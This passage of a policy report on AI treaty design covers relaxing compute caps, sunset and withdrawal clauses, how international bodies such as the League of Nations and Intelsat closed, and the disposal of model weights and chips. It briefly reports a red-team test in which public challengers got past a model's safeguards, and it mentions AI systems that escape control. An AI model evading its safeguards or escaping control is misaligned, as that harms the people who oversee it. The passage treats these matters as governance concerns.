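- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how far a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
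- **Precedent** is whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

Accuracy and verifiability often conflict, because the things that would best show that AI is safe are hard to measure. Finke's ratings are his own qualitative judgements:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
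| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body sets the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and this ranking changes which option wins. If "high" counts as 3, "medium" as 2 and "low" as 1, the fixed time limit beats preparedness by 9 points to 8 when all four criteria have equal weight. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness wins by 23 points to 19. His order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI. Governments that feared AI less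 might choose the time limit.

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. A council of experts could judge it by estimating how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, perhaps over 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke writes that the agreement should end if the danger is substantially lower with it in place, but this must be a slip, since that would be a reason to keep it. The sensible test is whether ending the agreement would add little danger. Governments might still reject the council's answer because they weigh unemployment against extinction differently or are more willing to take risks.

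The members could ask the experts narrower questions instead. They might require a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or a complete explanation of the internal concepts that lead to each output. Many developers think modern systems cannot be proven safe, so requiring a proof might keep the limits in place forever.

A test of resistance to misuse would be easier to run. Finke describes one in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers later opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the earlier result, members might have raised the limit a few weeks before learning that the safeguards were inadequate.

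Another condition could be that each government publishes a plan for coping with job losses and international tension. Inspectors could easily check that the plan existed, but a government could meet the condition with a bad one.

A training cap also limits any test of safety research, because researchers can study only the systems that the cap allows, and a method that controls those might fail on stronger ones. Members will therefore never have complete evidence before they loosen the limit. They could raise it in small steps and test the new models after each one. If they tripled the limit each time and spent six months on tests before each increase, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations would take five steps and two and a half years. A snapback could restore the old limit if a test went badly, but it should also restrict the use of models already trained under the higher one.

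### Why incident counts can mislead

A treaty that caps AI training could relax the cap if the number of AI-related incidents, such as frauds or cyberattacks, is low. Incidents could still be counted under the cap because people would go on using existing AI. But Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. The risk is realistic, because malicious actors already account for many incidents. A tracker he cites attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025, or 57 per cent, to such actors.

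Manipulation could also work the other way. A company that wanted the cap raised might settle victims' claims in secret, and a government might tell its agencies to classify an AI failure as human error. It is often unclear whether the system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

Even an honest count can be hard to interpret. If the use of AI doubled while each use became a third less likely to cause an incident, the total would change by a factor of:

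2 × ⅔ = 1.33

The count would rise by a third even though the technology had become safer. A rate per use would be better, but to calculate it, companies would have to disclose how much people used their systems.

The most serious weakness is that the incidents come from models below the cap, so they provide little evidence about the stronger models that would follow if the cap rose. Finke makes this point himself, so his "medium" rating for accuracy looks generous. A serious incident could reasonably delay an increase until inspectors had investigated it and ruled out sabotage, but a year without serious incidents should not automatically raise the cap.

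### Leaving the conditions to a later body

Finke recommends none of these conditions for the founding text, because experts currently disagree too much. He would instead have the organisation draw up conditions during the agreement's first five years. The members would have to accept them, because the organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax.

Deferral preserves flexibility, but it leaves a government unsure what it is joining. A state that expects great economic benefits from AI may refuse a cap without knowing what would lift it. The founders could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing at the start on the subjects the conditions for lifting the cap must cover. Finke names AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. He also proposes surveying American and Chinese experts, and asking AI companies to turn the safety conditions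 they already set for releasing a model into a standard that would justify further development.

Treaties might eventually do without relaxation conditions by restricting dangerous abilities directly, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help. A safe model would then be legal however much computation went into it. But nobody yet has a way to measure such abilities that a determined developer could not cheat.

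### Who may tighten and who may loosen

Many safety advocates would want tightening a limit to be easier than loosening it. A limit that is too strict delays the benefits of better AI, but members can raise it later, whereas one that is too loose may let a developer build a system that nobody can stop. The expert body might see the danger months before governments agree about it, so it should be able to act first.

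Critics can reply that such a rule would ratchet restrictions upwards, because the experts would tighten the limit after each alarming discovery, but reassuring evidence would rarely persuade enough governments to loosen it. Inspectors might want to protect their jobs, and the leading companies might like a limit that held back their competitors. Even Scher and colleagues, who favour strict limits, accept that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit.

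An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in each year there is a 30 per cent chance that new evidence justifies cutting the limit to a third, and an equal chance that it justifies tripling it. Members adopt 90 per cent of the justified cuts but only 30 per cent of the justified increases. Over ten years the average number of extra cuts is:

10 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.8

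The limit would typically end up about seven times lower (3^1.8) than where it started, although the evidence had been evenly balanced.

This argument depends on whether algorithms keep improving. If they improved about threefold a year, the effective computation allowed under a fixed limit would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, so a sevenfold cut would hardly matter. Leaving the limit unchanged would then loosen the regime every year without a vote, and easy tightening would offset only part of that. The ratchet becomes a real danger if a research ban stops algorithmic progress, because each cut would then have its full effect.

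The best compromise is to make tightening quick but temporary. The expert body could tighten a limit for 30 days, and a simple majority of the members could extend the change for a year. Keeping it any longer would take the same large majority as loosening, so neither side would have a permanent advantage. To stop the experts from simply repeating a cut that had expired, the treaty should require new evidence for a new one. It should also require the experts to publish a yearly opinion on whether each limit is still needed, and require the members to vote on any increase the experts recommend.

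An AI treaty could let any country adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires without waiting for the others, as the Montreal Protocol expressly does. Few governments would use that freedom to restrain their own leading companies while rivals followed only the common rules, but it would let a cautious country ban a system that the international body had allowed.

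## Closing an institution and handing over its work

Sometimes changing an oversight body's rules will not make it useful again, and its members will want to close it. International organisations close more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them ended within a decade.

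### How international organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, studies organisations with a written charter, at least three member states and a permanent staff or secretariat. She counts one as dead if its treaty has expired, its members have dissolved it, another organisation has replaced or absorbed it, or it has been inactive for about ten years. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, members dissolved 58, 48 became inactive and 40 merged. Only four ended because their treaties expired, so there is very little experience of closing an international body by sunset clause.

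If an AI inspectorate stopped operating without being formally dissolved, no one would have the authority to hand over its records or dispose of its chips. Some international organisations have ended this way. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the commissions that managed shipping on the Elbe and the Oder. Neither commission met again, but nobody formally dissolved them.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated how an organisation's features affect its risk of dying, given how long it has already survived. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to die as technical ones. Organisations with few members or no central structure were also at greater risk, and the risk was highest in the first three decades. Wars and other outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations died, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. The finding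 about membership is the least certain, because an organisation's success also affects how many members it has.

An AI inspectorate would be a new security organisation and might start with few members, so on this evidence it would be unusually fragile. A strong central staff would help.

Large organisations close much less often. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, call an organisation major if at least half of all states belonged to it, it had strong powers such as a court, or it employed at least 50 people. By their first count, 10 per cent of major organisations had died, against 33 per cent of minor ones. After checking doubtful cases by hand, they counted 21 major deaths since 1815. They leave out most mergers and replacements, which is one reason their death rates are lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's.

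Members often keep a large organisation because replacing it would be expensive, or because they can use its staff and buildings for something else. Its officials may also fight to save it. *The Survival of International Organizations* (2025), a book of six case studies, starts from the premise that leaders and staff have a strong interest in their organisation's survival. The officials of an AI institution would also supply much of the evidence on whether the danger had passed, so members would need an outside assessment.

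Many organisations survive without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52 per cent were working, 10 per cent were dead and 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept their offices open but made little progress on their mandates. Organisations that could attract good staff and let them make policy were more likely to stay active. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the companies it inspected, and those companies can pay far more.

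A dormant organisation can still be worth keeping. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade in its first fifteen years, then turned to security and built what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) argues that an organisation that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory until politics changes.

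That argument is weaker for an inspectorate. A dormant trade body does little harm, but governments might rely on an AI inspectorate that was still issuing certificates after its best inspectors had left. A sudden collapse is also dangerous, because inspections stop before anyone else can take them over. Founders could guard against inertia by publishing how many planned inspections took place each year and how many technical posts were empty. If the results were worse than a set level two years running, members would have to vote on whether to repair the body or close it.

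### The League of Nations

The Covenant of the League of Nations had no dissolution clause. When the members decided to close the League, they relied on the Assembly's general power to deal with any matter within the League's sphere of action.

The League of Nations already had a successor, the United Nations, which was founded in October 1945. Dijkstra and Debre explain that governments negotiated a new organisation because the United States had never joined the League and the Soviet Union resented being expelled from it in 1939. League officials played only a limited part in the negotiations, and at first they had no assigned seats at the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter. Even so, a 1939 League report provided the blueprint for the UN's Economic and Social Council.

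Thirty-four countries attended the League of Nations' last session in Geneva, according to JURIST's *League of Nations dissolved* (2010). On 18 April 1946 they dissolved the League, effective the next day. Hood, an Australian diplomat, cabled home that every resolution had passed unanimously (*Hood to Department of External Affairs*, 1946).

From then on the League existed only to wind up its affairs. The Assembly appointed a nine-member Board of Liquidation, which decided by majority and had to report to the members every three months. All secretariat staff had received notice effective at the end of July, but the Board could keep those it needed. The auditor stayed in office until he had checked the final accounts.

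The resolution also kept members and former members liable for what they owed. At the end of August 1946, unpaid contributions came to about 29.5 million Swiss francs. Eight months later, 21 countries still owed 11.1 million, according to *Board of Liquidation*, a 1947 note in the journal International Organization. The Board closed its accounts on 31 July 1947, according to Myers's *Liquidation of League of Nations Functions*, after taking more than 15 months to wind up an organisation that had already lost most of its staff.

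The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) sorted the League's treaty work into three groups rather than passing it all to the UN automatically. The UN would take over clerical duties, such as keeping the signed treaties and recording who had joined or left. It was willing in principle to continue technical work, once it had decided which of its bodies should do it. It would consider taking on political duties only if the parties to the treaty asked. Some work could not wait for these decisions, so the UN's Economic and Social Council was to take over the League's disease surveillance and drug-control offices provisionally, on or before the day the League dissolved.

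The League of Nations' property passed to the UN on a separate timetable. Under an agreement reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946), the League transferred its land, buildings, library and archives on 1 August 1946. The League listed the movable items and the UN checked the list. Donors' conditions on gifts still applied, and the liquidators could use their old offices free of charge. About 200 League officials later worked for the UN, which chose whom to hire.

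The worst gap concerned the mandates, former German and Ottoman territories that other countries governed under the League's supervision. The League of Nations (1946) recognised that this supervision would end but did not transfer it to anyone. It noted that the governing countries intended to carry on as before until they had agreed other arrangements with the UN.

South Africa used that gap in South West Africa, now Namibia. It refused to place the territory under the UN's new trusteeship system and argued that its duty to report had ended when the League dissolved. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty continued and that the UN should supervise it. South Africa rejected this advice, and Namibia did not become independent until 1990. A country under AI inspection could make the same argument if its inspectorate closed before the treaty named a successor.

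### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. By the 1970s many economists thought it kept fares high and protected established airlines from competition. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977, began loosening the rules and supported the law that closed the board.

The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in stages. The Board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and its power over domestic fares a year later, and it closed on 1 January 1985. Airlines had time to adjust, and Congress could have stopped the process if the early stages had gone badly. Because closure was the default, the Board's defenders would have had to pass a new law to save it.

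Closing the Civil Aeronautics Board did not end safety inspections, because Congress had already moved safety rules to the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 and accident investigation to the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967. An AI regulator that combined licensing, testing and accident investigation would be harder to close, because members who wanted to end its licensing might have to give up testing and accident investigation too. Separate units with their own legal powers would avoid this problem.

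Some of the Board's duties had to continue after it closed, including those covering international routes, consumer protection and subsidies for flights to small towns. The 1978 act assigned most of them to other departments, but Congress had to pass another law in October 1984, less than three months before the closing date, to fill gaps and change some of the assignments. That law gave authority over airline mergers to the Department of Transportation for four years, instead of to the Justice Department. In 1986 the Department of Transportation approved two large mergers that the Justice Department had opposed. The small-town subsidies were supposed to last ten years, but Congress extended them and later made them permanent.

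Most of this would be a useful model for closing a national AI regulator that had become unnecessary. It would be less useful for closing a captured one, since the Board's own leaders helped to close the Board.

### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, began under terms that its members had agreed to replace. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted an agreement quickly, to secure a victory over the Soviet Union in space and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system. The United States' partners accepted temporary American control in return for a promise of new terms later.

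The interim agreements of August 1964 gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions required another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans. For certain urgent matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement.

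To start the renegotiation, the agreements also required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the options and the United States to call a conference to consider them. The parties hoped to have permanent terms in force by the start of 1970. Talks opened in February 1969, but the new agreements took effect only in February 1973. The interim terms continued in the meantime, so the United States lost nothing by the delay.

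The United States eventually gave up control of INTELSAT. The definitive agreements capped US votes at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the satellite system. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave each country one vote in a new assembly, where decisions of substance needed a two-thirds majority.

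By the 1990s Intelsat had lost much of its business to other satellite systems and undersea cables, and with the Cold War over, the United States had lost much of its political interest in it. The members privatised it in 2001. A small intergovernmental body, with fewer than a dozen staff according to Dijkstra and Debre, remained to monitor the new company's public-service commitments. The company later went through bankruptcy, and a competitor, SES, bought it in 2025. That outcome was acceptable for a satellite operator, but if governments sold a project that had built AGI, a dozen officials could not supervise the buyer.

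### Would the same promise work for AGI?

MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, copies Intelsat's interim structure. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If they could not agree whether AGI existed, an expert committee would decide. The draft does not specify how the project would close or what would happen if the members missed the deadline.

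The United States would start with 52 per cent of the votes, enough to block any new terms that required two thirds. The promise could still have value, since the United States held a larger majority in Intelsat in 1969 and agreed to new terms anyway.

The American share could also grow. The draft offers 23 per cent of the equity for sale, and companies that buy it get no votes. If companies bought all of it, countries would hold the other 77 per cent, and the American share of the votes would be:

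52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent

This is just above two thirds. In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, major decisions also require the consent of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. Under the text alone, the United States might be able to write the permanent terms by itself.

The more serious problem is that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI is growing, a point Forethought acknowledges. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States cared most about early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to build. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

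A simple example shows how much this matters. Treat each country's share of the votes as its share of the project's benefits, and suppose new terms would cut the American share from 52 to 40. If the United States refuses, the other founders shut the project down with probability q, using the kill switches that the proposal gives them, and the United States gets nothing. Refusing is then worth:

52 × (1 − q)

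This is less than 40 if q is above 23 per cent, so a fairly weak threat is enough to make the United States negotiate. Now suppose AGI has arrived and the United States could rebuild the project alone, at some cost, and end up with 45. Refusing is worth:

52 × (1 − q) + 45 × q = 52 − 7q

Even if a shutdown is certain, this comes to 45, which is more than 40. The other founders' switches would still work but would no longer give them any leverage.

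Real governments also care about their alliances and reputations, and an American president might honour the promise for those reasons. The other founders could keep some leverage if they still supplied chip-making equipment that the United States could not replace. But five years is a long time, and both the president's motives and the founders' leverage could weaken before the deadline. Intelsat's members needed four years to negotiate new terms and bring them into force, and an AGI might help its owner replace foreign suppliers in less time than that.

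The founders should therefore agree on the permanent terms before AGI exists. Talks could start when AI systems were doing a stated share of the project's own research, which inspectors could measure earlier and more easily than AGI. The treaty should also set a fallback in case the talks fail, such as an automatic cut in the American vote to 40 per cent. The United States could then no longer preserve its formal advantage by delaying. It might refuse to join on those terms, but the other countries would find that out while they could still bargain.

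### What an AI body would leave behind

An AI body that closed would leave behind far more dangerous assets than the League of Nations did. The founding treaty should specify who receives each asset, because members that can't agree to keep the body may not agree on how to divide it.

| What remains | Who should receive it | What to destroy | Duty that needs a successor before closing day |
|---|---|---|---|
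| Model weights | A successor with equal security, or several governments that each hold part of the key | Models too dangerous for anyone to use, and all spare copies | Guarding the copies that survive |
| Controlled chips | Their owners if the limits have ended, otherwise a monitored site | Only chips that nobody can guard | Tracking chips and renewing their licences |
| Inspection records | The successor, or a neutral archive | Duplicates, and weapons recipes that no investigation needs | Settling disputes about past compliance |
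| Company secrets | The companies that supplied them | The body's own copies, except evidence in open cases | Enforcing confidentiality |
| Trained staff | The successor and national regulators | Their passwords and access keys | Incident reports and unfinished investigations |

The reason for closing should affect what happens to the weights and chips. If members close the body because the danger has passed, they can return most of the chips and perhaps release some models. If it closes because cooperation between members has broken down, those same steps could start a race. The treaty should treat any closure as a breakdown unless the members have formally found that the limits are no longer needed.

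Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, but encryption makes destruction easier. Since MacAskill's proposal requires six of the nine founders to unlock the stored model, any four could make it useless by verifiably destroying their parts of the encrypted weights. This works only if nobody has kept a decrypted copy or a duplicate of a destroyed part. Four founders could also destroy the model against the wishes of the other five, so the parts need protection during a quarrel.

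If an oversight body renews the licences that chips need to run, closing it would gradually shut down every licensed data centre, including those that run hospitals or power grids. If the body disabled the licence check to avoid this, its members would lose their control over the chips. A successor should therefore be able to issue licences before the old body stops.

The UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq is a useful precedent for handling a closed institution's records. The Security Council closed it in June 2007 and asked for strict control over archived information that could help somebody build weapons. That August, staff clearing its New York offices found packages from a 1996 inspection, which an inventory listed as containing phosgene, a chemical weapon. The packages held a harmless solvent, but they had been left there for years. An AI body should take inventory every year, because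 its forgotten items might include a working copy of a dangerous model.

When an inspection body closes, companies will want their secrets back and its successor will want to know what the inspectors learned. The body could return source code and training data but keep its own findings, such as how much computation a company had used. The successor should receive confidential material under the original conditions, as the UN did when it took over gifts made to the League of Nations. Former inspectors will still remember much of what they saw, so national law should let companies sue over a leak even after the body has closed.

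Staff will start leaving as soon as they expect their institution to close. The International Refugee Organization, a temporary body that resettled people displaced by the Second World War, had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and 677 at the end of 1951, shortly before it closed. It could manage with fewer because its camps were emptying. An AI inspectorate would need its best people until the last day, so it should pay them a bonus for staying and bar them for a time from joining companies they had inspected.

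The refugee body's successor, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, was ready in time but began with a budget of only $300,000, while the old organisation had $4.8 million for administration alone. The new office soon had to expand because refugees elsewhere still needed help. Before an AI inspectorate closes, its successor should run inspections alongside it for several months to show that it can do the work.

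All these plans assume that somebody is still in charge. To cover a sudden collapse, the founders could name in advance a liquidation board that would automatically take control if the governing council failed to meet for, say, three months. The board would need money that no member could withhold. The League took 15 months to wind up, so a reasonable minimum reserve would cover 18 months of security and record-keeping. The board should have no power to approve new training or relax any limit, so that nobody could gain control of AI development by preventing the council from meeting.

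## Putting the clauses together and testing them

Changing one clause usually changes how much members need the others. Helfer concludes from research on treaties that governments trade such clauses off against one another to reach an overall level of risk they can accept. Founders of an AI body should therefore test the whole draft at once, because clauses that each look sensible can still fail in combination.

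### How the clauses affect one another

A short term makes a withdrawal right less necessary. Suppose withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, and a member decides to leave at a random point in the term. If the treaty has a two-year term, the member would wait an average of 12 months for it to expire. A withdrawal right would shorten the average wait only to nine months, because half the time the treaty would expire before the notice period ended. With a ten-year term, the right would cut the average wait from 60 months to about 11.

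Fixed terms may also speed up treaty negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Governments may choose fixed terms for easier subjects, which would explain part of the gap. But Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, links fixed terms to greater uncertainty about the future, and the future of AI is very uncertain.

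Majority voting makes a right to withdraw more necessary. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, describes how the International Monetary Fund's founders used an exit clause in 1944 to attract countries that feared being outvoted. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that the right to leave "acts as a brake" on members with the most votes.

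A veto can be safer than an exit right if a member could gain a lot by leaving. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, suppose membership is worth 3 to a weaker bloc, leaving would be worth 4, and leaving without a legal right would bring a penalty of 5. With a free exit right, the bloc would leave. With neither an exit right nor a veto, the majority could push the bloc's benefit down to −1, so it would never join. With a veto but no exit right, it would keep its 3 and stay. This suggests that countries that could win an AI race should have a veto over changes to the treaty's purpose, but no easy exit. Countries that could not race can safely have an easier exit.

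Making rules easy to amend can reduce the demand for both short terms and withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that governments often leave an organisation after failing to change it from the inside. But if a majority can amend anything, the minority has a greater need for a way to leave.

Daßler and colleagues offer a way to decide which rules a majority should control. If members fear a shock that would hurt all of them, they want majority voting so that a few states can't block the response. If they fear a shock that would hurt only one member, each wants an exit right in case it is the one hurt. A better training algorithm weakens a compute threshold for everyone, so a majority should be able to adjust the threshold. An outsider that catches up mainly threatens the leading country, which will want some freedom to respond alone.

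### The three drafts side by side

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, plus two if the parties agree | Interim terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first |
| Withdrawal | Extraordinary events, 12 months' notice | Extraordinary events, four months' notice | **Silent** |
| Amendment | All members of the Executive Council | Parties agree on conditions for raising the cap; **silent** on lowering it | Two thirds of the votes |
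| Continuing duties | Surrender of large chip clusters before exit; Protective Actions afterwards | **Silent** | **Silent** on former members; outsiders lose AI trade if they break the training limit |
| Closure | **Silent** | Agreement can end, but **silent** on the new organisation's staff and records | **Silent** |

A member that wanted to leave Forethought's project would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's default rules.

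### Six situations

Suppose a member leaves to race. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it has 12 months to give up its large chip clusters, and any other member may act against a dangerous project without waiting for a vote. The departing state can block the surrender only by refusing to comply. The United States or China could also block surprise inspections of its own sites, which need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering. Under Finke's plan, nobody can hold the member back after four months. Rivals can be free at the same time if they give notice on the same day, but they start a month behind if they hesitate for a month. The founders of Forethought's project could immediately shut down the project's data centres, though not other chips that the departing state owned. Cutting off that state's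 AI trade would take two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it with its 52 per cent.

If the leading state captures the body, Finke's plan protects the other members best. They can leave after four months, and the organisation's conditions for raising the cap take effect only if the parties accept them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members outside the Executive Council have no veto, and they would lose their chip clusters if they left. Dismissing a Director-General who favoured one of the two countries would need that country's consent, so a captured Director-General could serve out a four-year term. In Forethought's project, the United States controls ordinary decisions from the start. The other members can block major decisions if they hold more than a third of the votes, but they have no agreed way to leave.

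When a compute threshold goes out of date, Forethought's project could change it fastest. Its draft leaves the threshold to the project and doesn't list it among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently change it alone in a day. Nobody else could block a change that served only American interests. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can also change the threshold within a day, but either the United States or China can end the change after 30 days. Finke's plan has no procedure for tightening the cap, so the parties would have to negotiate an amendment.

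Finke's agreement would end at the close of its fifth year if the renewal vote deadlocked, and one refusal might be enough to end it. Scher and colleagues' proposal has no renewal votes, but it requires the United States and China to agree on every budget and new Director-General. Either country could therefore block the budget and leave the training limits in force with nobody paid to check them. Forethought's draft sets a deadline for permanent terms but no consequence for missing it. The interim terms would probably continue, as Intelsat's did, and the United States could block any replacement.

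If an outsider catches up, Forethought's project can respond without anyone leaving, because it can train a stronger model. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The project's safety policy, which needs two thirds of the votes, could still forbid such a run. Members of Finke's agreement can respond after four months, and nobody can block them, but they have to leave the agreement first. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would restrict the outsider's chips immediately and could eventually use force. They don't need a vote, although an outsider with nuclear weapons might deter them.

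Finally, suppose the danger has been resolved but the body does not shrink. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Finke's agreement ends after five or seven years if the parties never agree on conditions for raising the cap. If they do agree, the new organisation decides whether the conditions have been met, and officials who want to keep their jobs could keep deciding that they have not. Forethought's project would pay its members a share of the profits, which would give them a reason to preserve its monopoly after safety no longer justified it, and the United States could block its closure.

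### An illustrative international package

This package is the author's illustration, not a published proposal, and negotiators could reasonably choose other numbers. It gives the four parts of the regime different terms.

| Part | Duration | If nobody acts | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building AI that nobody could stop | No end date | Continues | Every member to widen it; three quarters to narrow or end it |
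| Inspections and chip register | Until five years after the last training limit ends | Continue on the previous year's budget | Simple majority, with no vote for a state on its own inspection |
| Compute thresholds | Five years | Stay for two more years, then triple each year | Experts can tighten for 30 days and a simple majority for a year; two thirds to renew or loosen |
| Emergency halts | Three years for the power; 14 days for a first halt | Power continues for one year, then ends; each halt ends on its set date | To renew the power, most members overall and most of those without advanced AI |

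The ban has no end date because its purpose doesn't become outdated the way a number does. The best objection is that inspectors could stretch the ban's general wording to cover harmless research without a formal amendment. A court could correct the inspectors, but a cautious one might defer to the experts.

The inspections outlast the limits so that members would notice if anyone secretly resumed training. Scher and colleagues propose that each country register its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. They also suggest phasing in their treaty, starting with transparency. Founders could likewise bring the inspections into force before the ban, so that governments could see whether the inspections worked. The automatic budget prevents a single state from cutting off the inspectors' funding, but it also removes the members' easiest way to discipline a wasteful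 inspectorate.

The main objection to loosening the thresholds automatically is how fast the effective limit could rise. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, it would grow by:

3 × 3 = 9 times a year, or 729 times in three years

Two thirds of the members could stop this by renewing the threshold, but they might not do so in time. A sudden invention could also make the threshold too high. If experts can change it by no more than a factor of three between votes, an advance like the transformer, which cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, would leave it 2.4 times too high until the members met.

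Judges and then an expert panel would decide whether to extend an emergency halt, and no state could veto a halt to its own project. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. Daßler and colleagues suggest compensating major powers for lost influence, for instance with special veto rights. Founders could give both countries a veto over early increases in the compute thresholds. Neither could then be outvoted on an increase that let its rival gain a lead, and because the thresholds would rise automatically after seven years, neither could use the veto to keep the limits forever.

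Countries with advanced AI would give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and other members would give four. A member outvoted on a change to the body's powers or voting rules could leave sooner. Chips that a country obtained through membership would stay open to inspection after it left. The longer notice period resembles the special exit penalties that Daßler and colleagues propose for powerful members. Powerful members would call the longer period unequal, but their departure would endanger the remaining members far more than another country's would. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* finds that multilateral agreements are more likely than two-party ones to be easy to leave. If the great powers rejected unequal terms in the main treaty, they could put the longer notice period in a separate agreement with each other.

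The package also needs an escape clause for members threatened by an outsider. If the inspectorate confirmed that an outsider had crossed the threshold, members could train up to the outsider's level for six months without leaving. Helfer warns that escape clauses suspend duties just when compliance matters most. Members of one trade agreement he describes used such a clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed, but this became less common, and their successors relied more on challenging false claims before a dispute body. An AI treaty could let any member challenge the inspectorate's finding before judges, who would have two weeks to rule. The clause would still not help a government that learned of the outsider from a spy and could not share the evidence.

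The package also includes a liquidation board with its own reserve funds, because members could not count on raising the money during a collapse. They might object to leaving so much idle.

The package still fails if the United States or China decides to race and refuses to give inspectors access to its chips. The other members would learn of the refusal within days and could respond, but no clause can force a nuclear power to stop.

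### An illustrative national package

A national regulator can have a simpler arrangement because the legislature can change or repeal the law at any time. This illustration is also the author's.

| Part | Duration | If nobody acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prohibit dangerous models | Five years from the day it takes effect | Continues for one year, then ends | Legislature, by ordinary law |
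| Inspections and disclosure | No end date | Continue | Legislature, by ordinary law |
| Compute thresholds | One year | The regulator's proposed update takes effect | Regulator, unless the legislature passes a law against the update |
| Emergency halts | 14 days | End | A judge up to 60 days, then an independent panel for up to 90 days at a time |

The main argument against an expiry date for the power to prohibit models is that a hostile US president could veto its renewal. Inspections would continue after the power lapsed, so a later Congress would at least have current evidence if it wanted to restore it. Companies would object to permanent inspections because each one puts their secrets at risk. They could also complain that unelected officials would set the thresholds, though waiting for legislators to update them would often leave outdated thresholds in force. Two weeks may be too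 short to investigate an unfamiliar model, but the regulator could ask the judge for more time.

This package fails if the president and a majority in both chambers want to favour a company. They could repeal the whole law in a few days, and no expiry date or voting rule in it would stop them.

### A checklist for judging a draft

1. **Who controls renewal?** It is a warning sign if the party under inspection can block the renewal of the inspectors' mandate, their budget or a halt to its own project.
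2. **What happens the day after expiry?** An expiry date with no successor leaves chips, records and unfinished investigations with nobody in charge.
3. **Do inspections last as long as the limits?** If they end sooner, a member can cheat without having to change the rules.
4. **Can members tighten a threshold within days?** A number that only a full treaty amendment can change will soon be obsolete.
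5. **Who can loosen the limits, and on what evidence?** Be wary if the same officials set the test, judge the result and lose their jobs when members pass it.
6. **Who can afford to leave?** The terms are backwards if a small country would lose its computers while a great power could keep everything.
7. **Can members take back emergency powers?** Look for a leader who can extend them alone or replace the people who review them.
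8. **Does one vote control everything?** If the majority that adjusts thresholds can also rewrite the voting rules, one victory may be enough to capture the body.
9. **Where is the draft silent?** Silence on withdrawal or closure postpones the argument until the members no longer trust one another.
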